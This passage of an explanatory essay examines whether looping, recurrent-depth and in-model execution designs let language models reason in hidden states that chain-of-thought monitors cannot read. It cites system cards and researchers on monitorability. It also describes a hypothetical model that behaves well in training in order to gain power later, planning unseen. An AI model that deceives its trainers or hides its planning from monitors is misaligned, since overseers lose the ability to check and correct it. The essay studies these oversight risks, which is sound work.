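Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless class DiffusionGemma as having high depth, because they doubt that methods for decoding hidden states will keep up as models grow. Engels and colleagues warn that their result depends on how Google designed and trained this model, and that heavy reinforcement learning could make the hidden states harder to read. A company deciding what to train has to rely on a general rule, but tests like these are better evidence once it has a finished model.

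### Shorter reasoning in 2026

Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping, and that this alarmed safety researchers. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited its use. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, thinks the report is likely true but unconfirmed.

He explains looping with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that sends each token through the same 22 layers twice. It does as much computation as a 44-layer model and has about the same opaque serial depth, but stores only 22 layers' worth of weights. Looping twice is therefore no worse for oversight than adding layers, but a model that looped 50 times would be far deeper than any ordinary transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two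 of GPT-4's. Even a doubling would equal three or four years of growth at the rate Sheffield and colleagues estimate.

Other designs pass hidden states from one token to the next. In the full-bandwidth transformer, published in August 2026, each pass starts from the newly written token combined with the final hidden state of the previous pass. The model still writes text, but it can also continue a calculation in its hidden states for as long as it keeps writing. According to Raschka, a version with one billion parameters wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems without becoming less accurate, though the difference disappeared after further training.

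OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less useful to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because it is shorter and sometimes empty. OpenAI concludes that Astra seems less inclined to write out its reasoning and has less need to. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI attributes part of this gain to quirks in the tests. A model that calculates and reasons internally still has to act through tools, so a record of its actions remains.

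Raschka thinks reasoning may be shorter simply because the model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses 80 per cent more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, and few people would call Sol much less transparent for that reason. But Astra could still be doing more of the work unseen. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Sheffield and colleagues' paper, who wrote that Astra seems able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", which he called extremely concerning.

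Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. One reason is absorption, since models have become much smarter even without written reasoning. Models have also become better at controlling what they write, and they now mix reasoning with tool calls and messages. OpenAI avoids rewarding or penalising the reasoning so that training gives models no direct incentive to hide anything there. But it has to supervise many of the calls and messages, and the more these mix with the reasoning, the harder it is to keep the two separate. Delegating calculations to tools could therefore also make written reasoning less reliable.

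### Is a trace more transparent than a tool call?

Tzamos's claim that execution inside the model is more transparent than a tool call is partly right. Unlike ordinary written reasoning, Percepta's trace can't be an explanation made up afterwards, because the network works out the program's state from the trace at every step. The network also does very little between one token and the next. For seven layers, lists of 36 numbers and a trace of five million tokens, Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives a depth of 7 × (24 + 23 + 17) = 448, less than a quarter of their figure for Gemma 3 1B. This estimate is rough, because the formula assumes a more conventional design.

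At 20,000 tokens an hour, a person would need about 250 hours to read the hard Sudoku's trace. A program could check the trace instead, but it would have to work out what each instruction should have done. That would make it an ordinary interpreter, the tool Percepta's network was supposed to replace.

Anyone who has the program and its input can run it, so the network's trace only confirms that the network followed the program. It is usually more important to check whether the program was the right one to run. A person can do that only by reading the code, and they can read it just as well when a tool runs it.

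Some tools are opaque, such as a remote service whose code is secret, but a logged Python script can be inspected. Moving execution into the model can make the computation less transparent, because Sah's arithmetic circuit and the looped computers produce answers without writing a trace of their steps.

Taken literally, Sheffield and colleagues' rule would count none of the tokens in Percepta's network as readable, because the network never learned from human text, even though every token has an exact meaning. They recommend excluding specialised networks, but the same problem would arise if someone built an interpreter like Percepta's into a general model.

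### Does hidden arithmetic matter?

An overseer can check that 4,817 × 6,392 = 30,790,264 without knowing how the model got it. The steps of the multiplication contain no information about the model's aims, so the overseer loses little by not seeing them.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, does a lot of harmless hidden arithmetic. It repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers twice in each of its 61 layers, which adds about 100 steps each time, or about 12,200 in all. These steps give the model an unusually high depth, which Sheffield and colleagues consider a flaw in their measure because each calculation uses only 16 numbers and nothing the model has learned. They conclude that this arithmetic could not contain dangerous reasoning.

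They are concerned about planning. For example, a model that behaved well in training in order to gain power later would have to develop a strategy, look for problems in it and revise it. They expect this to take many dependent steps, which today's models would have to write down.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that shallow circuits can add and multiply, but that most theorists believe no shallow circuit can plan exactly when chance affects the result of each action. To choose the best action today, an exact planner works out how good each situation would be on the last day, then on the day before, and so on back to the present, and each round needs the previous round's results.

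This applies to exact plans for large problems, which a model may not need. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network picks strong moves in one pass without searching, so training can replace some planning with good judgement. Short plans may also fit into the thousands of sequential operations in a single pass.

How a model absorbs arithmetic therefore matters more than whether it does. Sah's circuit adds, subtracts and multiplies, but gives the model no extra capacity for planning. Looping, or passing hidden states from token to token, gives a model more sequential steps for any purpose. If a company adopted either method to make long calculations more reliable, the model could also use the extra steps to plan.

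Written arithmetic can also reveal what a model is considering. Suppose an agent compares two suppliers and writes that 480 parts at $62 each cost $29,760, while 455 at $66 each cost $30,030. A reader can see which options it compared and that it chose by price. If the agent does both calculations internally and names only the supplier it chose, the reader can't see what it compared or why it chose that supplier.

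Researchers do not yet know how much of models' recent progress without written reasoning comes from better planning. Ward and colleagues' benchmarks test many skills together, so the time horizon measured on them can't distinguish a model that plans further ahead from one that only calculates and remembers better.
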